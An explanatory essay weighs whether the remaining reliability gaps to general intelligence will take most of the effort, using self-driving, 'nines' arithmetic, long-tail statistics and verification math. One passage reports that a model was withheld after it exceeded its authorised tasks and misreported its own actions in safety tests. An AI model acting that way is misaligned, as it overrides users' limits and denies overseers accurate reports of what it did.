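# Whether the last gaps to general intelligence are the hardest

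## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one system to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, at human level or better. Most researchers think that no system has it yet, and they disagree about how much more effort it will take. One view, the last-mile claim, is that AI systems can already show most of the abilities AGI requires, but fixing their remaining shortfalls will take most of the total effort of reaching it. The main example given by people who hold this view is self-driving cars, which drove well in demonstrations decades before any company offered rides without a driver.

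The phrase "last mile" comes from telecommunications. A telephone company spreads the cost of a trunk line over thousands of customers, but the final stretch of wire serves a single house, so the shortest part of the network can cost the most per customer. Other industries borrowed the phrase for any final stage that is disproportionately expensive for its length. Applied to AI, it means that the remaining failures are rare and varied, and engineers may have to deal with many of them one at a time.

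### The terms

How far AI is from general intelligence depends on the definition, and definitions differ considerably. Andrej Karpathy, who cofounded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, counts a system as AGI if it can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard. In January 2026 he said AGI must have every human cognitive capability, including the kind of invention that produced general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes these remarks with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen has the loosest standard of the three. TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months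 ago* (2026) reports his view that the best models became as smart as a person in the first half of 2026.

Under Andreessen's definition, general intelligence has already been achieved, so there is no last mile left. There may be no last mile under Hassabis's definition either, because if no system can produce a new theory of physics even once, AI lacks an ability rather than needing to refine one it has. The claim best fits definitions in between, such as Karpathy's, under which a system might do nearly every task at its best and still fall short of a competent employee.

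A language model is a program that learns to predict text from very large collections of it. An agent, in the sense used here, is a language model that uses tools to take a sequence of actions toward a goal someone gives it, such as fixing a bug in a program. It issues a command, receives the result, chooses the next command based on that result, and continues until it stops or runs out of time. Karpathy uses the word in a stronger sense, for something like an employee or an intern one might hire. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, remarked that this was not the definition he preferred. The definition matters because a forecast of ten years until agents work in Karpathy's sense comes close to a forecast of ten years until AGI.

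A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task under chosen conditions, whereas a deployment relies on the system under whatever conditions arise. Benchmarks are more like demonstrations, because their makers choose the tasks in advance and a wrong answer harms nobody. For example, a bank that has seen an agent repair a fault in a test program has seen a demonstration, and it deploys the agent when it lets it change the bank's payment software overnight, unsupervised. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a group at Princeton that evaluates agents, argued in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's job. His group tries to measure the other factors that matter in deployment.

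### Where the claim comes from

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the comparison with cars in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked him how long it would be until AGI. Sutskever declined to give a number. He said that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and that he steadied his own judgement by thinking about Tesla's self-driving. He said "it looks like it does everything", but that it still had a long way to go in reliability. He thought language models might be in a similar place.

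Sutskever's version of the claim was mild, since he spoke of "some more work" rather than most of the work. When Patel asked him to suppose that language models had produced little economic value by 2030, he said he would pick reliability as the explanation, because people would still have to check every answer. He said twice that he did not expect that outcome.

Karpathy went further in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy proposed the decade of agents instead. His first reason was that agents lacked enough intelligence, the ability to handle more than text, skill at operating a computer, and continual learning, meaning the ability to remember what they are told. When Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy offered no calculation. He said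 he had watched people make predictions in the field for about 15 years and considered the problems tractable but difficult, and that when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade.

Karpathy's second reason came from his five years at Tesla. Some kinds of work, he said, have a large gap between demonstration and product, and the gap is widest where failure has serious consequences. He called closing this gap a "march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% success is two and 99.9% is three. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, the team got through two or three more while he was there, and others were still to come.

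Retellings of the interview tend to omit two qualifications. First, Karpathy applied the march of nines only where errors have serious consequences. He included production software, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but excluded casual programming, in which someone lets a model write code that nobody will depend on. Second, he called self-driving "not even near done", so he was not offering it as a finished project whose duration could be measured. He said the driverless fleets were small and not yet economical, and that remote staff still helped the cars, though he admitted that he did not know the details. By "done" he meant a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. Patel raised several objections to the comparison with driving, and Karpathy granted some of them, in particular that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

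He later called ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI", although he considered himself five to ten times more pessimistic than many public forecasts (Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, for example, expected systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

Readers applied the term "last mile" to the argument at once. In *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* (2025), a comment thread on the interview, one reader wrote that complexity of any kind has a long tail and that going from 90% to 100% would be very hard, and another replied that the last-mile problem was inescapable. These anonymous remarks are not evidence for the argument, but they show how natural the inference seems, which is a reason to check it.

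Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of what he had said. In November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he thought that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that by March 2026 he had typed hardly a line of code since December. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in May to work on training its models. He therefore has a stake in the subject of his later statements.

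The reversal is strong evidence against Karpathy's verdict of October 2025 that agents "just don't work", at least for programming, but weaker evidence against the march of nines. That winter he complained that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and he advised anyone whose code mattered to watch them closely. Subtler errors had replaced the simple ones, which is roughly what someone who believes in a last mile would expect. But he had predicted that agents would need ten years, and within about two months they were doing most of his programming under supervision. That miss weakens his intuition as support for a long last mile.

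### Why the question is open in late 2026

Events in autumn 2026 gave both sides evidence. In October, Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had all underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Robert Wiblin had already noted in July that models could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, and that they were improving faster than the available tests could measure (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy wrote in October that advanced agents could finish in weeks what had taken leading specialists years. He mentioned 722 manuscripts on frontier mathematics that mathematicians might be checking for some time, but he also thought that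 most professionals "still see only a modest uplift". On September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and misreported its own actions in some tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the model as better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the user's limits. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it was hard to train an agent both to push through obstacles and to stop where it should. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

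### The argument in four premises

Neither Sutskever nor Karpathy laid the argument out in steps. The following version does, and it is stronger than the one either of them gave.

1. AI systems can now demonstrate most of the abilities that general intelligence requires. What remains is reliability (how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average), the long tail (the many situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of what a system meets) and new situations.
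2. In comparable efforts, self-driving cars above all, the part that remained after the first good demonstrations took most of the work.
3. Cognition resembles those efforts in the respects that made the remaining part so laborious.
4. So most of the work of reaching general intelligence, and most of the time, lies ahead.

The first premise is closer to Sutskever's view than to Karpathy's. In October 2025 Karpathy thought that models lacked whole abilities, and he compared them to schoolchildren with perfect memories who can pass doctoral quizzes. Someone who agrees with him can still believe that most of the work lies ahead, but their reason would be the missing abilities, and the history of self-driving cars would be less relevant. The premise is also false if agents are already about as dependable as the people who do the same work.

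The second premise is about a share of the work, which can't be calculated without a total. If Karpathy is right that driving is nowhere near done, the work so far gives only a lower limit on the work needed after the first demonstrations. That helps the claim, since the amount can only grow. But it also means that driving, the main precedent, shows only that this last mile has been long, not how long a last mile is. Driving is also a single case, which the claim's proponents chose because it fits.

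The argument depends most on its third premise, and Karpathy's own condition shows where that premise might fail. He tied the long march to tasks where failure has serious consequences. But in many of the tasks general intelligence covers, an error takes only a minute to correct, as when a model drafts a letter that its user reads before sending. If only the high-stakes tasks are like driving, the last mile could be long for surgery or payment systems and short for much office work.

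The fourth joins two conclusions, one of which can be true without the other, because the same amount of work takes less time when more people, money and machines go into it. In April 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved, which is much the same list Karpathy gave the previous autumn. But Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, and had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029 by October 2026. Marcus, who shares Hassabis's demanding definition, expects no AGI this decade. So people can agree on what AGI is, and largely on what is missing, and still differ by many years on when it will arrive. thezvi, who found a decade far too long, saw the disagreement with Karpathy as one about pace. Karpathy expected progress to continue at about its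 past rate, while thezvi expected rising investment, and AI's own help with AI research, to speed it up.

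## What it means for the last part to be the hardest

People who agree on what AI systems lack can still disagree about how hard the rest will be, because "hardest" has at least four meanings. The last part of a project may take the most labour, money or calendar time, or it may be the most difficult in kind, meaning that nobody yet knows how to do it. These often go together, but not always. A company can make an online service more reliable by buying spare computers, which takes money and little labour, or by assigning engineers to the problem, which takes labour and keeps them from building anything new. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes how reliability can use up both computing resources and engineers' time.

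The calendar time a task takes can also differ from the labour it takes. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman (2003) studied projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and finish in about twice the planned time. In one, a semiconductor firm planned to develop a computer chip in 34 weeks. At the deadline the project seemed to be 79% complete, but tests of the prototype then revealed major faults. The engineers revised the design, and tests of the second prototype revealed more. The firm finished in week 81, so the last fifth of the apparent work took more than half of the time.

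Ford and Sterman simulated how work moves through such projects, and they argue that the stall can happen even when staff and money are ample. Some steps take a minimum time however many people work on them, and others can't start until earlier steps are done, as when a building crew can't hang steel on an upper floor until the floor below is in place. In such a project the last part takes the longest but not necessarily the most labour, and hiring more people helps little. The chip project in their example was also never really 79% complete. Some of the work that the firm had counted as finished contained undiscovered errors, so part of what looked like a hard last stretch was redoing earlier work.

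The last-mile claim is about total effort, so it concerns labour and money first. It concerns dates only indirectly.

### Counting in nines

Engineers who run dependable systems measure reliability in nines because percentages become hard to read near 100. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. The number can be fractional, so a system that succeeds 95% of the time has about 1.3 nines, and one that succeeds half the time has about 0.3.

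The same progress looks different on a percentage scale and on a scale that counts nines. Suppose a system starts at 90% and improves by one nine every year. On a chart of percentages, it gains 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and seems to stall just below 100%. Its failures per 10,000 tasks fall from 1,000 to 100, then 10, then 1. A chart that counts nines uses a logarithmic scale of failure rates, so each of these tenfold cuts is a step of the same size.

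Which scale is more useful depends on how much harm each failure does. If every failure does the same small amount of harm, the percentage scale is right, and each nine is worth less than the one before. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $900, so the company should pay for it only if it costs less than that. By the same calculation, the previous nine was worth $9,000.

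Counting in nines fits better when the benefit comes from no longer having to check. An accountant whose software gets one entry in ten wrong has to read every entry, and she probably still does at one in a hundred. She may stop at one in 100,000, and most of the saving comes then. Sutskever had this benefit in mind when he named unreliability as the most likely reason for language models to disappoint.

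### What each nine costs

Karpathy's rule is that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If a job needs five nines, the last one takes 20% of the work, and everything after the first takes 80%. A harsher rule is that each nine takes twice as much work as the one before. The five nines then take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of work, 31 in all. The last nine takes 52% of the total and everything after the first takes 97%, so a team with a demonstration that works 90% of the time has done about 3% of the job.

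The Technium's *The March of Nines*, a post on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, repeats two pieces of workplace folklore. One is the same as Karpathy's rule, and the other is that each nine takes ten times the time and money of the last. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of a talk, attributes the tenfold rule to Dolgov, who helps run the driverless-taxi company Waymo. The summary is weak evidence because it describes the early demonstration as both "at best 1% of the work" and the first 90% of it. Google says the increase from one improvement to the next can be as high as a hundredfold. None of these sources gives data for its figures.

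| Cost of each nine | Share of effort on the last of five nines | Share after the first of five nines | Share after the first of two nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before (Karpathy) | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| As much as all earlier nines together | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Twice the one before | 52% | 97% | 67% |
| Ten times the one before | 90% | 99.99% | 91% |

Many people who quote Karpathy credit him with one of the steeper rules. Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, a post for a company that sells safety software for AI, wrote that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, and then quoted Karpathy saying that every nine is the same amount of work. In Machine Brief's *Karpathy's 'March of Nines' Framework*, each nine gets "exponentially harder and more expensive", and in Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026), each one is "harder than the last". Under Karpathy's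 own rule, the last part is the hardest only because it contains so many nines, each as hard as any earlier one.

The misreading is close to a true observation. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy's rule says, the work per failure removed rises steeply because fewer failures remain. Over 1,000 tasks, the second nine removes 90 failures and the third removes 9, so each failure removed in the third takes ten times as much work. People who disagree about whether the work gets harder may be measuring it differently, some per failure and others per nine.

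The difference matters when people turn a rule into a forecast. Kelly expects Waymo to need at least another decade and another $25 billion before its cars can drive with almost no human help, because the company has spent about $25 billion so far and is "several nines away". That follows from Karpathy's rule only if Waymo has as many nines left as it has already achieved. If it had only one left, Karpathy's rule would predict less than another $25 billion in spending, and the tenfold rule would predict more than $200 billion.

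It is also unclear how Karpathy could know that each nine takes the same amount of work. He gave Patel a rough count of two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, which is between twenty months and two and a half years for each. That count is too loose to distinguish constant work from a moderate increase. It also can't show how much work the first nine took, since Karpathy saw a nearly perfect demonstration drive by an early Waymo car around 2014, years before he joined Tesla. The 80% figure assumes that the first nine, including the invention of the basic methods, took no more work than each later one. If it took much more, a smaller share of the work remained after it. Still, Karpathy's view is a first-hand impression, and the steeper rules have less evidence than that behind them.

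The best-known rule of this type is older and concerns development time. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs joked that the first 90% of a program's code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Jon Bentley printed it as the "Rule of Credibility" in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a 1985 column of slogans that programmers had sent him. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists it under its now usual name, the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*. The percentages add up to 180 because they are shares of the planned time. The last tenth of the code takes half of the actual time, so each line of it takes, on average, nine times as long as an earlier line.

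Bentley advised readers to take all the slogans in his list with a grain of salt, but Cargill's ninety-ninety rule describes a real problem. A senior manager told Ford and Sterman that his company's products took 225% of the projected time on average, which is worse than Cargill's 180%. The rule is about bad planning, though, and can't be converted into nines of reliability. Having 90% of a program's code written doesn't mean the program works 90% of the time, and it may not run at all. Anyone who uses the rule to argue about AI needs to explain what corresponds to the code and what corresponds to the plan, and nobody has ever written a schedule for general intelligence that the work could overrun.

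### How many nines are enough

The shares above depend on how many nines the job requires. If 90% is good enough, a system that succeeds 90% of the time is finished. On Karpathy's rule, half the work remains after the first nine if the job needs two nines, 80% if it needs five, and 88% if it needs eight. According to the essay *Five Nine Problems*, a lot of software engineering today stops at one nine or at best two, although some problems need five or more in correctness, availability or speed.

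A natural target is how reliable people are at the same work. Kelly estimates that human drivers cause an injury about once in a million miles and a death about once in 100 million, which is six nines and eight nines per mile. By contrast, a rule of thumb in Bentley's column is that 20% of the forms people fill in contain bad data. That is 80% success, or 0.7 nines, so a machine that filled in forms correctly 90% of the time would already do better than people. The 20% figure is a programmer's impression from 1985 and deserves little weight. But if people have only one or two nines at much of what they do, the last mile to matching them is shorter for that work than for driving.

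The number of nines also depends on the unit. Patel mentioned a common estimate that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, though the two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. Per mile, that driver has 5.6 nines. Per year, the same driver has less than one, because the chance of a mistake in a year is one in seven. A claim that a job needs five nines therefore has to specify a unit, such as per mile, per invoice or per year. Comparing the human record per mile with the machine's record per project can make AI look unfairly bad, and swapping the units can make it look unfairly good.

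Patel himself raised the unit problem for programming. A coding agent that works without stopping produces seven years' worth of human output in much less time, so if it makes as many errors per line as a programmer, it makes far more per month. He was responding to the common claim that self-driving took so long because a car, unlike a coding agent, has to go years without an error. Karpathy agreed and added that general software engineering has more surface area than driving.

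Human level is the right target for deciding whether a system is AGI, because it is part of the definition. In a company, colleagues catch some of a programmer's mistakes in review, so a lone agent should be compared with a lone programmer or given the same review. For deciding whether to rely on a system, the target can be higher or lower than what people achieve. Google sets its reliability targets by use. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its products for businesses because adding features quickly mattered more. It also points out that someone on a phone that works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one.

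Google also distinguishes between failures that count equally in an error rate. An address book that sometimes fails to show a profile picture is annoying, but one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger may justify shutting the service down. A constant low rate of errors also differs from a rare total outage, even if both produce the same number of errors. This second distinction is a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than people in some jobs, because ten thousand clerks make different mistakes on different days, while ten thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

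The choice of target can matter more than the rule used to estimate effort. Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time at work where people succeed 97% of the time. To match them, it has to go from 1.30 nines to 1.52. On Karpathy's rule, with fractions of a nine counted proportionally, about 15% of the total effort remains. If the buyer instead requires five nines, 74% remains for the same system under the same rule.

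### Many small fixes or one missing idea

The arithmetic so far assumes that more effort keeps improving reliability, which is not always true. Suppose two programs, Alder and Birch, read and pay suppliers' invoices for two different companies, and each handles 95 invoices out of 100 correctly.

Alder fails for hundreds of unrelated reasons, such as a smudged scan, an invoice in two currencies or a date in a foreign format. Each cause its engineers fix lowers the failure rate a little. They can estimate how much work remains from how long recent fixes took.

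Birch reads everything perfectly but keeps no memory from one invoice to the next, so it fails whenever the right payment depends on something the supplier wrote earlier. Another year of work on scans and currencies would leave it at 95%. Giving it a memory would cut its failure rate almost to zero at once, but working out how might take an afternoon or thirty years, and we can't predict which from the program's past progress.

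Both programs are "95% done", and both have 1.3 nines. Alder's remaining part may take most of the total labour without containing a single difficult problem, while Birch's poses a difficult problem but may take hardly any labour. The cost rules apply only to Alder. Birch's score also depends partly on its customers. At a company where 40% of invoices depended on earlier messages, the same program would get about 60% right and would not seem nearly finished.

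In principle, one can tell the two situations apart simply by sorting the failures by cause and checking whether more of the same work keeps reducing them, but the sorting is difficult in practice. Birch's missing memory would cause a duplicate payment one day and a forgotten discount the next, and its engineers might write a special rule for each. They could do this for years while the failure rate slowly fell, and believe that their system was like Alder.

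The opposite mistake is also possible. Dolgov told the podcast host John Collison in March 2026 that Waymo's fourth-generation system, which began commercial service in Chandler, Arizona, in 2020, contained many small machine-learning models. For the fifth generation, the company made AI the backbone of the whole system, and he called the result a "big discontinuous jump". Anyone estimating the remaining work in 2020 would have estimated the wrong work if they assumed the old design would keep improving fix by fix.

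Real projects usually fall between Alder and Birch. Kelly thinks each additional nine requires a new method, such as extra backup systems or a different way of organising the company, rather than more of the same. If he is right, improving reliability takes a series of modest inventions, and effort still produces progress, though less predictably. Marc Donner of IBM described a similar pattern in a rule in Bentley's column. He wrote that 80% of his programming bugs were syntax errors, 80% of the rest were trivial logic errors, and 80% of what was left were pointer errors, which involve references to places in a computer's memory. The remaining 0.8% were hard, so a programmer could remove 99.2% of the bugs without fixing any of the hard ones.

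Experts in one field can disagree about which situation they are in. Collison suggested that driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises, would gradually improve and converge with driverless taxis. Dolgov disagreed. He said that a general vision-and-language model retrained to output a path for the car drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions, which may be enough for driver assistance but falls short of driverless operation by orders of magnitude. Closing that gap, he said, takes additional machinery, including a simulator and a model that judges the driving. He called the step a qualitative jump but wouldn't say it was impossible. Karpathy expects Tesla's approach, which started with cars that people supervise, to scale better than Waymo's. Each man favours the approach of a company he has worked for, so neither opinion settles the question.

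In October 2025, Karpathy described both kinds of gap in AI. He spoke of pockets of behaviour that need patching when a product is used in the real world, which is Alder's situation. He also said that models lack continual learning, which looks much more like Birch's. The march of nines offers a way to estimate the work of patching, but not the work of achieving continual learning. If most of the remaining failures of AI agents trace back to one or two missing abilities like that, the last part could be the hardest kind of problem and still take little time.

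## Why rare failures are expensive to find and remove

The rules about how much effort each nine takes came with no explanation of why it should take so much. Statistics and engineering offer several explanations, at least for a system like Alder, whose failures have many unrelated causes. All of them depend on assumptions that better methods can make false, so the assumptions matter as much as the formulas.

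### Most kinds of situation are rare

Zipf's law describes collections in which a few kinds are common and most are rare, such as the words in a book. The most common kind turns up twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, so the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to 1/i. If there are N kinds and a system handles the k most common, the share of cases it handles is

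(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

Suppose Alder's invoices come in 50,000 kinds with these frequencies.

| Kinds of invoice handled | Share of invoices handled |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 16,000 | 90% |
| 44,600 | 99% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of kinds the system handles adds about 20 percentage points. Reaching 90% takes 16,000 kinds, and reaching 99% takes another 28,600. Reaching 99.9% takes only about 4,800 more, because the list is nearly exhausted. If the list never ends, the frequencies have to fall faster than 1/i, since otherwise they would add up to more than 100%. When they fall as 1/i², each further nine multiplies the number of kinds the system must handle by ten, and when they fall as 1/i^1.5, by a hundred.

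Alder's engineers don't have the list, either. They learn that a kind of invoice exists when one arrives. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considered the same case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, and found that about 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind. The chance that the next example belongs to a kind the system has never seen is also about 17%, because the calculation is nearly the same. Ten times as much experience would lower that chance to about 2%. But if there were 5 million kinds, it would be about 42% after 50,000 examples and still 28% after 500,000. How much experience is enough therefore depends on how many kinds there are, which nobody can observe directly.

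Feldman wanted to explain why image-recognition models memorise their training examples, including the odd and mislabelled ones. He argued that a learner that has seen a kind only once can't tell whether it is so rare that it won't appear again or moderately rare and likely to return. A learner that ignores all such examples will therefore make errors on the moderately rare kinds. In his worked case, this adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate. Even the best possible learner, choosing among ten labels, gets about 15% wrong, because it has to guess on the kinds it has never seen.

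Feldman's theory assumes that a learner can't work out the right answer for a kind of case without seeing an example of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but considers it unclear how far it applies to more typical datasets. But many rare situations are combinations of familiar parts. A smudged invoice in Swiss francs may be a new kind of case, but a program that can read smudges and convert currencies doesn't need to see an example of one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's result to argue that memorised rare examples can also be combined in this way.

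*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a driving model could handle types of situation missing from its training data. The researchers sorted recorded driving into 23 types and withheld two from training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and queuing to turn. A model trained on 50,000 recordings predicted the human driver's path much worse in those two situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million recordings the gap narrowed sharply, and on the highway obstacle the model did better than on the comparison types. The researchers think it combined fast driving with slow manoeuvres around obstacles, which it had seen separately. Both withheld situations have obvious familiar parts, though, and the test compared predicted paths with recordings instead of letting the model drive.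 The results show that a system can handle some types of situation it has not trained on, but they don't establish that it can handle the strangest ones.

### Rare events add little to training

Rarity also slows learning from events that have already occurred. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its parameters, and it estimates the best direction for each adjustment by averaging over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, considered the case where only a small share of the examples, ρ, is relevant to safety. The other examples add noise to the estimate but contribute nothing to the average direction. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if training ignored the irrelevant examples. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the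 network needs at least 1/ρ times as many to estimate the direction with the same precision.

Liu and Feng suggest that ρ, the fraction of moments that are critical, could plausibly be one in a million for driving. A training run that needs a billion moments of driving when the irrelevant ones are filtered out would then need a million billion without filtering. This assumes that a routine moment adds as much noise as a critical one, which they argue is most realistic early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The factor of a million is therefore better read as a worst case.

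Engineers could address this by training only on the critical moments, but they would first have to recognise them. Liu and Feng point out that training on crashes is not enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a crash recording may also be irrelevant, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

When engineers can identify a model's weak spot, adding examples of it can bring large gains. Zheng and colleagues held their training set at 2 million recordings and raised the share of two rare types on which their model did badly. When they went from 643 to 2,569 examples of joining a main road from a side road, the error on that type fell by nearly a quarter. By the trend they fitted across all their data, quadrupling the whole training set would cut the average error by about the same proportion. But that would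 take 6 million more recordings, while quadrupling the rare type took fewer than 2,000. This is the strongest argument for the view that the long tail is manageable, although each gain applies to only one type, after someone has found it.

Engineers can use simulation to produce rare cases on demand. Waymo has run tens of billions of simulated miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its engineers can have a simulated car cut across three lanes of a freeway as often as they like, with the surrounding traffic reacting to whatever Waymo's car does. But a simulator can only produce events that its designers, or the data behind it, made possible. Waymo says there is "no substitute" for driving with nobody at the wheel, because this brings up situations that simulations and human supervisors smooth over. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI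 shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has an obvious interest in this view, since its accumulated miles are worth most if rivals can't find a shortcut, but it also has more experience than almost anyone of what simulation misses.

Liu and Feng mention another possible way to avoid the curse of rarity. People usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, and few learners meet a serious emergency in that time, so they must be drawing on something other than examples of emergencies. A machine that reasoned well enough from ordinary experience might avoid the curse too, and that single general improvement would remove many rare failures at once. In 2022 they considered how to achieve this for safety-critical systems an open problem.

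### Proving that a failure is rare takes many trials

Showing that a rare failure is gone takes work beyond removing it. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it succeeds N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives pN = ln 20, or about 3. After N trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three.

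If an AI system pays 300 invoices without a mistake, its owners can be confident only that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong. Showing that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong takes 3,000 invoices without a mistake, and one in 10,000 takes 30,000. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore takes ten times as many invoices to verify, even if engineers made the improvement in an afternoon.

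*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

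Those miles must be free of deaths. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars' death rate were the same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. That means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

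This conclusion depends on the size of the fleet. At the same speed and hours, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months, and Waymo alone had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Developers can also track more common harms, such as injuries. Police reports recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock's argument still holds for a developer with a small fleet that wants to prove its safety before carrying any passengers, but a company that expands gradually collects the evidence while it operates.

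AI agents that work on computers are easier to test than cars, because a company can run 3,000 copies overnight. But the rule of three applies only if the trials resemble the work the agent will do, and 3,000 attempts at fixing the same bug are weak evidence of how it will handle other bugs. The rule also applies only to the version tested, so when the developer releases a new one, the old trials are only indirect evidence about it.

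The effort of verifying a system is relevant to only part of the last-mile claim. A system can be generally intelligent whether or not anyone has verified it. Verification can delay a hospital or bank from relying on the system, but it is not part of building it.

### Fixing failures one at a time

Engineers have studied the process of testing a machine, fixing each fault that appears and testing again since at least the 1960s. J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed that the average time between failures tends to grow as a power of the total test time. Larry Crow later gave the pattern a statistical form at AMSAA, a US Army analysis agency, and engineers call it the Duane or Crow-AMSAA law. If the time between failures is M₁ after T₁ hours of testing, then after T hours it is

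M = M₁ × (T/T₁)^α.

The exponent α measures how fast the machine improves. Adding a nine of reliability makes the time between failures ten times as long, which takes 10^(1/α) times as much total testing. The number of faults that engineers have to find and fix grows by a factor of 10^((1−α)/α).

| Exponent α | Growth in total test time for one more nine | Growth in total faults fixed for one more nine |
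|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 215 times |

Exponents between about 0.3 and 0.5 are typical in practice, and 0.6 is unusually good. At an exponent of 0.5, a machine that has run for 1,000 hours and now fails every 10 hours has had about 200 faults so far, because it failed more often at the start. To get it to run for 100 hours between failures, its engineers need a total of 100,000 hours of testing and about 2,000 fixes.

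A long tail of faults should produce this law, because the most frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer to show up. If engineers fix each fault the first time they see it, and the frequency of the i-th most common fault is proportional to 1/i², the law's exponent is one half. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i^1.5, the exponent is one third. The exponents that engineers see in practice therefore fit an endless tail of faults whose frequencies fall faster than the 1/i of Zipf's law.

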